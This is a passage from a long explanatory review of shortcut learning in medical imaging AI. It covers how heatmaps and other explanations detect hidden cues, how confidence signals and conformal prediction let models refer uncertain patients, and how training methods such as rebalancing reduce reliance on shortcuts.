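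The researchers planted shortcuts in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs so that they would know the right answer in advance. In the hand X-rays, for example, they added a hospital tag to the images of children who had not reached puberty. The other shortcuts were a striped pattern and a slight blur in the background. The researchers counted a model as relying on a shortcut only if adding it to other images changed the model's answer to the class linked to that shortcut more than 85% of the time. For comparison, they trained normal models, whose answers changed less than 10% of the time.

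The study tested heatmaps and two other types of explanation. Concept activation measures how strongly a model's output depends on an idea the user chooses, such as "hospital tag". Training point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a particular answer.

When the researchers knew about the shortcut and tested images that contained it, heatmaps and concept activation could reveal the tag and the stripes but were worse at revealing the blur. Heatmaps also sometimes highlighted a shortcut that the model did not rely on. To simulate an engineer who doesn't suspect a shortcut, the researchers compared explanations from shortcut models and normal models on images with no shortcut in them. None of the methods reliably distinguished the two kinds of model, which makes sense for heatmaps because they cannot highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

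The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants who did not know about the possible shortcuts failed to detect them, whichever type of explanation they saw. Among those who did know, only concept activation helped, and only when the shortcuts were visible. Dog photographs are an unusual substitute for medical scans, but they probably made the task easier, because most people know what a dog looks like.

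*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a little more reason for hope, as its subtitle suggests that some explanations may be effective for finding unknown shortcuts. It proposes a common way to score different types of explanation on this task. Even if an explanation scored well, the developer would still have to work out what the shortcut was, which people found hard in the earlier experiment with clusters of photographs.

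### Comparing three models at once

Some shortcuts are invisible to people even when a heatmap highlights the right place. A network can often tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, for example, though doctors generally cannot. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method that looks for such shortcuts by comparing heatmaps from three models.

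Suppose a developer worries that a model for detecting fluid around the lungs has learned to use the patient's sex. OSCAR compares this model with one trained for the same task on data where fluid is equally common in men and women, and with one trained to predict sex. For each model, it ranks regions of the X-ray by their average heat in each image, then takes each region's median rank over all the test images. The developer then measures how closely the three rankings agree. If the breast area ranks near the top for the suspect model and the sex model, but near the bottom for the balanced model, the suspect model is probably using sex as a shortcut.

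Achara and colleagues tried this on chest X-rays, brain scans of people with and without Alzheimer's disease, and photographs of celebrities. The results were stable when they repeated the training, and the measures rose and fell with the strength of the link between sex and the label in the training data. Reducing the influence of the suspect regions also narrowed the gap in accuracy between groups. This method is more systematic than looking at heatmaps one by one, and it does not depend on a radiologist being able to see the hidden cue. But the developer must suspect a particular characteristic, have it on record for every patient, and have enough data to train the balanced model. Adebayo's engineer could have used OSCAR to find the hospital tag only if she had already thought to look for differences between hospitals.

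Achara and colleagues describe an older approach in which researchers cluster the heatmaps and look for strategies the network uses across many images. Researchers don't have to suspect a problem in advance to do this. Others examine the network's internal numbers, as Pedersen and colleagues did with their probes in MedCLIP. However, a network may contain information about a patient's age or sex without using it for the diagnosis.

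In *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues reviewed 173 papers and examined 37 in detail. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's movements.) They concluded that most machine-learning studies of medical images neither test for shortcuts nor report any. So the limits of the available methods are only part of the problem. Even a simple test for a known shortcut, such as covering the markers on an X-ray, would be better than none.

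### Is reliability enough?

Some philosophers doubt that doctors need explanations. Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has always relied on treatments nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium steadies mood is still uncertain. Doctors are justified in using these drugs because there is evidence that they help. Plausible explanations, by contrast, have often led doctors to use treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma similarly argued in 2021 that a doctor can be justified in believing an opaque model's output if the process that produced it is reliable, which developers can show through testing and a record of successful use.

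Human experts are opaque too. A radiologist may recognise a cancer at a glance without being able to explain exactly how. Hanhart and Zohar accept this but reply that a colleague differs from a model because a doctor can question a radiologist, point out something in the patient's history and hear the radiologist reconsider. The radiologist is also responsible for the report. When an opaque model is wrong, responsibility may fall on someone like the junior doctor in the emergency department, who could not check its reasoning.

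Hanhart and Zohar also point out that radiologists make different mistakes from one another, whereas a model will fail on the same kinds of patients at every hospital that uses it. A second radiologist may therefore catch what the first one missed, but a second copy of the model will not catch the first copy's errors.

The contrast is less sharp in practice. Hanhart and Zohar cite a study by Lebovitz and colleagues of three hospital departments where radiologists used AI. Radiologists in only one department worked through their disagreements with the system. Those in the other two tended either to accept its answer or to ignore it. The radiologists who worked through disagreements had chest scans that they could scroll through, adjust and compare with earlier ones, while colleagues with a single X-ray of a hand had little to work with.

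People can also test an opaque model in a limited way by changing its input. Mangalam and Kiyono suggest changing one of a patient's blood results to see whether the predicted risk of sepsis changes. DeGrave and colleagues similarly swapped the markers between X-rays in their COVID-19 study. Beth's doctor could erase the crosses from her scan and run the model again. If the result fell from 85% to 10%, the doctor would learn more from this than from most heatmaps, but would have to suspect the crosses first.

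The hardest objection to trusting a model because of its demonstrated reliability concerns unusual patients. Hanhart and Zohar argue that a model's reliability is measured across a population, while a doctor has to decide about one person. They describe a 58-year-old with diabetes whose eye scan an approved AI system has cleared. The system caught 87.2% of cases in its main trial, but this patient's image is close to the lowest quality anyone tested it on. The trial figure does not show whether the doctor should rely on this result.

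Stated that generally, the objection would count against all medical evidence, including the evidence for drugs and blood tests, because it all comes from groups of people and doctors have to apply it to individuals. The problem is choosing the right group. Suppose a model is right for 9,500 of 10,000 patients, but for only 40 of the 100 who have had part of a lung removed. If a doctor knows nothing about a patient, 95% is a fair estimate of the chance that the model is right. The fair estimate drops to 40% once the doctor knows about the operation, but finding that figure requires testing the model on such patients. Average reliability doesn't solve the problem of unusual patients, but measuring reliability separately for each important group would solve much of it.

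The comparison with drugs also gives opaque models only limited support, because trials of aspirin and lithium measured what happened to patients who took them, while many tests of medical AI measure only whether its predictions match old records. The pneumonia networks were excellent by that standard. London, Durán and Jongsma could fairly reply that this was the wrong test, and that the project should have run a trial in which doctors acted on the predictions. Such a trial might well have exposed the asthma problem, but only after people with asthma and pneumonia had been sent home, and only if it included enough of them for the extra deaths to stand out. The researchers found the problem by reading one rule, before any patient was harmed.

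## Can a model warn that it should not judge a particular patient?

A hospital could accept a model that fails on some kinds of patients if the model reliably passed those patients to a doctor, which researchers call abstention. Abstention requires a signal, available before anyone knows the diagnosis, that separates the cases the model can handle from those it can't. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, the model's own confidence separated these cases better than heatmaps did, but still only modestly well.

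If a model's answer and its warning signal are both wrong, the failure is silent. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) uses the term "silent failure" for a wrong answer with a high confidence score.

### Unusual patients and wrong answers

Some warning systems look for inputs unlike the training data, and others look for answers that are probably wrong. Unusual inputs are easiest to detect when they are obviously the wrong kind of image. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) mentions chest X-rays that end up among photographs of the retina. No answer about such an image could be useful, so a filter can reject it.

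*Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) tested programs that outline organs and tumours on scans. The programs did worse on average when the scans differed from the training data, but they still outlined some of those scans well. They also failed on several scans that resembled the training data, especially in patients with kidney tumours or COVID-19. A hospital that referred every unusual scan to a doctor would give doctors some work the program could have done, and would still miss the program's failures on ordinary scans.

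In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt and colleagues (2022) compared nine methods for scoring a model's confidence on six sets of medical images. They found that a method can get better at detecting unusual images, or produce better-calibrated probabilities, without getting better at identifying the model's wrong answers.

A hospital may still want to know that an image is unusual even if the model classifies it correctly. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that the model may be right by coincidence, in which case nobody should rely on it for similar images.

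### How to compute a warning signal

The simplest signal is the top predicted probability. A network gives each possible diagnosis a raw score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a diagnosis = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all the diagnoses

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. A hospital might refer every patient whose top probability is below 80%.

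Top probability can be misleading when the decision threshold is far from 50%. Experts often recommend a 10% threshold for ovarian tumours, which makes a woman with a 12% risk of cancer a borderline case, although the model gives "benign" a probability of 88%. Chapagai and colleagues therefore measured each patient's distance from the threshold in log odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). The distance is 0.2 for this woman and 2.2 for a woman with a 50% risk, who is well past the threshold even though her top probability is the lowest possible.

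Another approach is to get several answers about the same patient and see whether they agree. Developers can train several models separately, which multiplies the computation needed, or use dropout, which switches off random parts of one network and repeats the calculation. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) found little benefit from more than 20 to 30 repetitions. Developers can also alter the image in ways that should not matter, such as flipping it left to right, as Chapagai and colleagues did. If a model gave 80% for the original and 45% for the mirror image, the two answers would disagree by 35 points. In *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026), altered copies identified errors better than dropout in all 24 main comparisons.

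The last common signal ignores the model's answer and measures how far the patient is from the training data. If **z** is the list of numbers, or features, that a network computes for a new patient just before its final answer, **μ** is the average list for one diagnosis in the training data, and **Σ** records how much the features vary and how they vary together, the Mahalanobis distance *d* is given by:

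*d*² = (**z** − **μ**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**z** − **μ**)

The developers calculate the patient's squared Mahalanobis distance from the training data for each diagnosis and keep the smallest result. With one feature, this is the number of standard deviations from the average, squared. With more features, it also takes unusual combinations into account. Adults who are 190 cm tall are not very rare, nor are adults who weigh 50 kg, but an adult with both measurements would be far from the training data. As this example suggests, detectors can also work on patient records. *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI* (Azizmalayeri, 2026) examines their use with clinical prediction models.

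### Rulers on skin, writing on ultrasound scans

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) tested these signals on both tasks in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*. They trained networks on photographs of skin lesions without rulers and on breast ultrasound scans without annotations. They then added 478 images with rulers or annotations, which the networks had never seen. The table gives AUROCs across both tasks and two network designs.

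| Signal | Telling marked images from unmarked ones | Telling right answers from wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.49–0.56 | 0.62–0.66 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.73–0.77 | 0.52–0.62 |

Top probability was close to useless for noticing the marks, and distance was poor at identifying errors.

The researchers also erased the marks by copying in nearby parts of the same image, ran the networks again, and found that some answers had been right only because of the mark. Keeping only the confident answers improved accuracy, but it also raised the share of answers on marked images that were right only because of the mark. An unfamiliar mark can make a network more confident if it resembles a pattern that went with a diagnosis in training. Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend using both signals together. When they did, the remaining answers were more accurate and fewer came from marked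 images, but more patients had to be referred.

### Referring the 200 least confident cases

Suppose a model judges 1,000 patients at the hospital where it was trained and gets 100 wrong. The hospital refers the 200 patients about whom the model is least confident, and these include 60 of the errors. At a new hospital, the model makes 160 errors, and the same rule catches only 25 of them.

| | Training hospital | New hospital |
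|---|---|---|
| Errors among all 1,000 patients | 100 (10%) | 160 (16%) |
| Errors among the 200 referred | 60 | 25 |
| Errors among the 800 the model still judges | 40 (5%) | 135 (17%) |

Abstention halves the error rate at the training hospital, but at the new one the error rate among the remaining patients is slightly higher than it would be without abstention. Referring 200 patients at random there would have caught about 32 errors, more than the model's abstentions caught, so the model is, if anything, more confident when it is wrong.

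A model's coverage is the share of patients it still judges, here 80%, and its selective risk is the share of those patients it gets wrong. A risk-coverage curve plots the selective risk at every level of coverage. If the signal is good, the risk falls steadily as the model judges fewer patients.

Abstention can work very well on familiar data. In *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Imaging via Mamba State Space Models*, referring the half of the organ images on which the model was least confident cut the error rate on the rest from 10.3% to below 1%. However, *Evidential Uncertainty in Blood-Smear Image Classification* notes that such results are retrospective. Researchers rank the test cases after collecting them all, so they can refer exactly the least confident half. A hospital has to fix a cut-off in advance, such as 80% confidence, and with that cut-off the model might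 refer 50 of 1,000 patients at a new site, or it might refer 500.

Srivastava, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Rescuing referral failures during automated diagnosis of domain-shifted medical images*, trained a model to detect diabetic eye disease in American photographs and tested it on photographs from India, a situation close to the new hospital in the example. The model's AUROC fell from 0.94 over all the Indian patients to 0.91 on those who remained after the least confident 50% were referred, and to 0.82 after 70% were referred. The model had confidently given some healthy eyes a higher probability of disease than it gave many diseased ones, and these false alarms made up a larger share of the remaining cases as more patients were referred. Dropout did not solve the problem.

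Abstention still removed errors overall. Averaged over all referral rates, the model's accuracy on the Indian photographs was 90%, compared with 86% with no referral. Its confidence also tended to be low when it missed disease. Missing disease is more dangerous than a false alarm, because a patient with a false alarm will normally see a specialist.

### Nine confidence scores on four kinds of image

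Bungert and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests, using chest X-rays, skin photographs, lung nodules on CT scans and microscope images of cells. They blurred, brightened or otherwise degraded some images, and held back whole hospitals, laboratory batches or certain kinds of lesion from training. To score a confidence measure, they removed cases one at a time, least confident first, and averaged the error rates among the cases left at each step. The table shows this average when the model's top predicted probability is used as the confidence measure.

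| Images | Like the training data | Degraded | New hospital or batch | New kind of lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3% | 18.6% | 23.1% | – |
| Skin lesions | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 49.3% |
| Lung nodules | 6.7% | 8.2% | – | 12.1% |
| Cells | 13.3% | 55.6% | 32.4% | – |

The figures combine the decline in the classifier's performance with any decline in its confidence scores, so they don't show how much each contributed. But a hospital would have to deal with both. The skin model performed well on photographs from new clinics but at about chance level on lesion types missing from its training data.

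None of the more elaborate scores reliably beat top probability. Averaging over repeated runs with dropout helped slightly on most tasks, lowering the figure for chest X-rays from a new hospital from 23.1% to 22.1%, but made no difference to the skin model. One method performed best on skin photographs from a New York cancer centre but poorly on those from a Barcelona hospital, so a hospital could not rely on results from elsewhere to choose a method. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about image classifiers in general in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022). Chapagai and colleagues cite a large 2026 evaluation by Steinmetz and colleagues as further evidence that no score consistently beats simple baselines under realistic shifts.

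Simple baselines have some value at real new hospitals. When Chapagai and colleagues kept only the more confident half of a model's positive findings, the share of false alarms fell by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model and the site. For one model in Hanoi, it fell from 57% to 42%. That would save doctors some work, but they would still need to check the remaining findings before acting on them.

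A network's design can also affect whether it fails silently. *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* compared three designs that mostly failed on the same outside scans. In the failed scans, the highest tumour probability was about 98% for one design and between 28% and 46% for the other two. That first design also outlined dozens of non-tumour regions per scan, so its high probabilities were often outside the tumour.

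Disagreement between separately trained models may be more sensitive to a change of hospital than a single model's confidence is. In *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026), which used brain tumour scans, disagreement among three networks rose when the data shifted, in cases where a single network's confidence did not fall. But the practical gain can be tiny. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* describes a model whose AUROC fell from 0.994 to 0.723 on images from different equipment. Averaged over all levels of coverage (the share of cases the model judges), its accuracy was 77.9% when a single model's confidence was used to choose which cases to withhold, and 78.6% when a group of models was used.

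### Why a familiar cue defeats the detectors

All these signals have trouble detecting errors caused by shortcuts. Dora, the invented patient, has ovarian cancer, but nobody marked her scan with crosses. Most training scans without crosses showed benign tumours, so the model gives "benign" a probability of 96%. If the model's features mainly record whether there are crosses, her scan will also be close to the average benign one. Training five models would not help if all five had learned to use the crosses, because they would agree. Disagreement is more useful for the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues studied, where the cue a model uses depends on chance because the training data do not determine it.

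Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, gave an early demonstration with photographs of birds. They trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using pictures in which 70% of waterbirds appeared on water and 70% of landbirds on land. They then showed it pictures with no birds, some of them landscapes with the familiar water or land and others unrelated, such as indoor scenes and house numbers. They set each detector to accept 95% of ordinary bird pictures. An ideal detector would have accepted none of the birdless pictures in the table.

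| Signal | Unrelated pictures accepted | Empty landscapes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 48% | 75% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1% | 69% |

The distance measure was nearly perfect on the unrelated pictures but failed to flag more than two thirds of the landscapes, so a developer who tested it only on pictures of house numbers would have missed the problem. The network classified about 94% of the empty water scenes as waterbirds.

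The learned shortcut is only part of the explanation, because an empty lake resembles a picture of a duck on a lake no matter how the network was trained. When the researchers made the background useless for predicting the bird, another detector, based on the network's raw scores, still accepted 60% of the landscapes. It accepted 74% when bird and background were strongly linked, but results varied so much between training runs that this increase is uncertain. The strong link had a clearer effect on unrelated pictures, raising the share accepted from about 19% to 51%.

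*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that slight changes in imaging can make a model less accurate without moving an image far enough from the training data to trigger a warning based on that distance.

### Abstention can widen the gap between groups

When a model relies on a shortcut, abstention can also harm the patients for whom the shortcut fails. Suppose 20 patients have fluid around the lungs but no chest tube, and a model that relies on tubes gets 12 of them wrong, most with high confidence. If the hospital refers the eight patients with the least confident predictions, and six of those predictions were right, the model is wrong about ten of the remaining 12. Its accuracy falls from 40% on all 20 patients to 17% on those it still judges.

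Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, looked for this pattern in five datasets, including 156,848 chest X-rays labelled for fluid around the lungs. Letting the model abstain raised average accuracy in all five. In the chest X-rays, as the model judged fewer patients, accuracy in the worst-performing group sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell. When the task was to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy in the worst-performing group fell. Where every group improved, the groups already doing well usually gained more. On a language task, for example, judging only half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst.

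Abstention did help every group when the models had first been trained to be about equally accurate across groups. That training, which the next section discusses, requires group labels.

### Conformal prediction

None of the signals so far comes with a guarantee. Conformal prediction offers one by giving a list of possible diagnoses instead of a single answer. It needs a calibration set, which is a group of patients with known diagnoses whose data the developers did not use for training. Suppose the set has 99 patients and the hospital wants the list to include the right diagnosis 90% of the time.

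For each calibration patient, the developers calculate an error score, which is one minus the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis. They sort these 99 scores and take the 90th smallest. If that score is 0.8, the list for a new patient contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%. A patient with probabilities of 55% for pneumonia, 30% for heart failure and 15% for chronic lung disease would get a list of two, pneumonia and heart failure. A long list is a warning that the model cannot narrow down the diagnosis.

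The guarantee follows from a simple argument about ranks. If the new patient comes from the same source as the 99 others, the new patient's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores. The chance that it is among the lowest 90 is therefore 90%, and whenever it is, the true diagnosis is on the list. In general, if *C(X)* is the list for a patient with input *X*, *Y* is the true diagnosis and *α* is the error rate the hospital will accept:

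*P*(*Y* is in *C(X)*) ≥ 1 − *α*

This holds even if the model is opaque, badly calibrated or bad. The only assumption is exchangeability, which means that reordering the patients would not change the probabilities.

A change of hospital breaks that assumption. If a new scanner makes the model give lower probabilities to the true diagnoses, the new patients' scores will tend to be higher than those in the calibration set, so they will no longer be equally likely to fall at any rank. If, say, a quarter of them are now above 0.8, the lists will contain the right diagnosis only 75% of the time. The stated rate will still be 90%, and the lists themselves may not show the difference.

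The guarantee is also an average over patients, like overall sensitivity, so it can hold even when the lists omit the right diagnosis for a small group. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* therefore measures success separately for each grade of eye disease, focusing on severe cases. One of its test collections had only 84 images of the severe grade, so its estimate for that grade is imprecise.

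Developers can restore the guarantee for a new hospital by recalibrating on its own patients. *Noise-aware dynamic convolution for improved generalizability of retinal disease diagnosis* does this, with a separate calibration for each site. Recalibration requires local patients with known diagnoses, and a small number may not be enough. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2026) point out that the guarantee holds for a calibration set of any size, but that its practical value depends heavily on the size. With 19 patients, the guaranteed 90% is an average over all the calibration sets a hospital might have collected, and there is about one chance in 12 that the true figure for the set it actually has is below 80%.

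Even a valid guarantee may not help much. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) observes that predictions can become too wide to inform a decision. In medicine, a list of every possible diagnosis always contains the right one, but it doesn't help a doctor choose a treatment.

### When a language model should decline to answer

*GLiDE* (2026) describes two ways a language model can abstain. The software around the model can withhold any answer below a chosen confidence, or developers can train the model to choose "I don't know" as one of its answers. A hospital can adjust the confidence cut-off at any time, but the model's use of "I don't know" depends on the examples used in training. A system can also use both methods.

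Confidence cut-offs can work well for text. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) tested a small language model on 1,218 questions, and the model got 89 (7.3%) wrong. Setting aside the least confident 20% of its answers removed 64 of those errors and left 2.6% of the remaining answers wrong. This result is somewhat better than the training hospital's in the worked example.

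The results for medical questions are less encouraging. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites two 2026 studies, by Cocchieri and colleagues and by Machcha and colleagues, as evidence that models rarely abstain when it matters clinically, and that a more accurate model is not necessarily better at abstaining when it should. It also cites work by Lechuga Lopez and colleagues in which abstention harmed patients with under-represented conditions, even though the model's probabilities looked well calibrated overall.

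Abstention also relies on doctors doing well on the cases the model declines to judge. OmniMed-Jev cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who were told that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians who had no model. Perhaps some took the abstention as a sign that there was nothing definite to find. At the training hospital in the worked example, the 5% error rate covers only the 800 patients the model still judges, which amounts to 40 errors. If doctors got 30 of the 200 referred patients wrong, the hospital would make 70 errors in total, and if they got 60 wrong, it would make 100, as many as the model made alone.

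## Can training make a model less brittle?

Developers can have a model abstain on its hardest cases and leave them to a doctor. They can also try to train the model so that fewer cases are hard for it. Most training methods for this aim to stop the model from relying on a shortcut or performing poorly on a small group of patients, and each depends on an assumption about the data that developers often can't check.

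### What each remedy assumes

Collecting data from more hospitals reduces a model's reliance on a shortcut only if the shortcut fails at some of them. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) shows this with Colored MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits divided into three parts. Colour usually points to the right label in two parts and to the wrong one in the third. Models trained on the first two parts do badly on the third. The gap between the worst and typical results stayed large when the researchers added training data in which colour was a slightly weaker guide, but it shrank considerably when they added data in which colour was misleading.

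Training on slides from many hospitals does not guarantee a less brittle model. The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection of tumour slides, draws on more than 140 institutions. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that each site code in the collection stands for one institution and one type of cancer. A model that recognised which site code a slide belonged to could identify the cancer type without analysing the tissue.

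Developers who know about a shortcut can rebalance the data they already have. In the earlier scanner example, the mark appeared on 1,900 of 2,000 sick patients' images and 100 of 2,000 healthy patients' images. If the developers show the model each of the 200 exceptions 19 times as often as any other image, the mark appears equally often among the sick and the healthy, and no longer helps predict the label. This requires a record of which images have the mark, and enough exceptions that the model doesn't memorise them. It wouldn't work on the COVID-19 dataset that DeGrave and colleagues reconstructed, because that dataset had no exceptions.

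Another option is to alter the images, for example by cropping out the corner with the mark or changing colours at random. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes this as removing features, because a model that sees the same tissue in many colours learns to ignore colour. It works if the developers guess correctly what will differ at the next hospital, and if that feature isn't also a sign of disease. Correcting the colour may remove useful information, because laboratories stain tissue to help pathologists tell its parts apart.

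Worst-group training changes what the training procedure tries to achieve. If *θ* stands for the model's internal numbers and *ℓᵢ*(*θ*) for its loss on patient *i*, ordinary training looks for the *θ* with the lowest average loss over all *N* patients:

minimise (1 ÷ *N*) × sum of *ℓᵢ*(*θ*) over all patients

Worst-group training calculates the average loss *Rₖ*(*θ*) separately for each subgroup *k*, and looks for the *θ* that makes the largest of these averages as small as possible:

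minimise max over *k* of *Rₖ*(*θ*), where *Rₖ*(*θ*) = (1 ÷ *Nₖ*) × sum of *ℓᵢ*(*θ*) over the *Nₖ* patients in subgroup *k*

Suppose one model has an average loss of 0.1 on 950 common patients and 1.5 on 50 rare ones, while another has a loss of 0.2 on both groups. The first model has the lower overall average, 0.17 against 0.20, so ordinary training favors it. Worst-group training minimizes the highest subgroup loss, so it favors the second model. In practice, it gives more weight to whichever subgroup currently has the highest loss. It protects only the subgroups that developers have labeled, although the labels can come from clustering images by appearance, as in Masroor and colleagues' work.

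Feature disentanglement tries to keep information about the disease apart from information about the shortcut. The network's features for each image are divided into two halves, one for predicting the disease and the other for predicting the shortcut. During training, the procedure minimises:

prediction loss + *λ* × statistical dependence between the two halves

The weight *λ* sets how strictly the procedure separates the features from the shortcut. In an adversarial version, a second classifier is trained to detect the shortcut from the features, and the main network is trained to make that classifier fail. Both versions normally need a label for the shortcut on every training image. They also assume that the shortcut has no real connection with the disease. Sex affects the risk of breast cancer, for instance, so a model that lost all information about sex would lose relevant information.

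Finally, developers can train a "teacher" model on data without the shortcut, then train a "student" model to copy the teacher's answers on a larger dataset. If the teacher's answer doesn't depend on the scanner mark, using the mark won't help the student predict it. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) cites work by Boland and colleagues in which the student also copies the teacher's intermediate layers. The method needs enough clean data to train a good teacher, and the student would also learn any shortcut the teacher uses.

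### Ten training methods on the same images

Müller and Berens compared ordinary training, rebalancing, adversarial training and three kinds of disentanglement. They also tested adversarial training and each kind of disentanglement in combination with rebalancing. They used chest X-rays, retinal scans and, as a simpler test, handwritten digits. On the X-rays, the task was to find fluid around the lungs, and the shortcut was the patient's sex. On the retinal scans, the task was to find drusen, small deposits under the retina, and the shortcut was an artificial filter that imitated scanner noise.

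The researchers selected the training images so that the shortcut matched the label 95% of the time. In the X-ray training set, almost all the men had fluid and almost all the women did not. They then tested each model on the collection's standard test set, a set where the shortcut had no link with the disease, and a set where the link was reversed. The table gives AUROCs for seven of the ten methods.

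| Training method | X-rays, standard test | X-rays, link reversed | Retinal scans, standard test | Retinal scans, link reversed | Minutes to train (X-rays) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 2 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 19 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 14 |
| Distance correlation with rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 3 |
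| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 52 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 5 |

When the link was reversed, the ordinary X-ray model did slightly worse than chance. Rebalancing, the simplest remedy, recovered nearly all of the loss. The more complex methods added at most 0.01, well within the variation between training runs. They helped more on the retinal scans, where rebalancing with distance correlation reached 0.98 in every run, while the results for rebalancing alone varied considerably.

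The methods in the last three rows without rebalancing differ in how they measure dependence between the two halves of the features. Distance correlation is high if images that are far apart in one half also tend to be far apart in the other. The mutual information method is slow because it trains an extra network to estimate how much information one half contains about the other. On the digits, it took more than eight hours, compared with one minute for ordinary training.

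Maximum mean discrepancy did poorly, and Müller and Berens suggest this may be because it is sensitive to how the features are distributed. A simpler reason may be that, as they used it, the method rewards the two halves for having the same distribution. Identical copies meet that goal, so the penalty doesn't stop the network from storing the shortcut in both halves. This fits their results on the retinal scans, where either half was usually enough to detect the filter.

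A model can also keep information about a shortcut without relying on it. After ordinary training, a simple classifier could predict the patient's sex correctly from the disease half of the features for 85% of X-rays. Rebalancing lowered this to 67%, and adding distance correlation lowered it to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Yet the models trained with these two methods were about equally good at finding fluid when the link between sex and fluid was reversed.

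The 95% link existed only in the training data, so the standard test can't measure how much accuracy the remedies lose at a hospital where the link still holds. The ordinary model might well have scored highest there. The remedies also helped less when the link was weaker. On the digits, they made little difference until the shortcut matched the label more than 85% of the time, though on the X-rays some helped with weaker links. Each experiment also had only one shortcut, which the researchers knew about in advance. A real dataset may contain several, as DeGrave and colleagues found with COVID-19, and a model prevented from using one can rely on another.

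### Age, sex and race in chest X-rays

Links between disease and sex are rarely as strong in hospital data as in that benchmark. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied the links that occur naturally by training 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, the collection that represented the new hospital in the OODSelect study. The models were trained to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, or the absence of any finding on an X-ray. Some had ordinary training, while others used rebalancing, worst-group training, adversarial removal of patient characteristics, or a general method for improving robustness.

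To find out what the models had learned about patients, the researchers froze each model's features and trained a simple classifier to predict age, sex and race from them. The features contained a lot of information about all three, although nobody had trained the models to predict them. Models for skin and eye images also encoded the patient characteristics the researchers could check.

The researchers then compared how often the models missed disease in different groups. They call the difference the fairness gap. It reached 30 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those over 80. For one eye disease, it was 43 points between younger and older adults, but for skin lesions the gaps were under two points.

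Models that encoded more about a characteristic usually had larger gaps. For age and the "no finding" task, the correlation was 0.82. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the models used age as a shortcut. If a disease is rarer in young adults, even a well-calibrated model will give them lower scores on average, and with one threshold for everyone it will tend to miss more of the young adults who have it.

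At the training site, ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart had a gap of about 20 points between the youngest and oldest groups. Worst-group and adversarial training could close the gap at that site with little change in AUROC.

For the "no finding" task, models with smaller fairness gaps had larger differences in calibration between groups and a lower positive predictive value. The conflict between fairness and calibration is partly mathematical. When a disease is much more common in one group than another, a model generally can't give both groups equal error rates and equally trustworthy probabilities, so a hospital has to decide which it needs more.

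The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from five other collections. Models with a higher AUROC on the original collection usually had a higher one on the new ones too, but fairness carried over less reliably. For five of the 16 combinations of disease and patient characteristic, the fairness gaps in the original and new data were negatively correlated, so models that were fairer on the original data tended to be less fair on the new data. Three more combinations had a weak positive correlation. The other eight had at least a moderate positive correlation, which reached 0.98 for fluid and age.

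Equal error rates at one hospital depend on that hospital's patients and scanners, and a move can affect one group more than another. For men and women, the arithmetic is:

gap at the new hospital = gap at home + (rise in women's error rate − rise in men's error rate)

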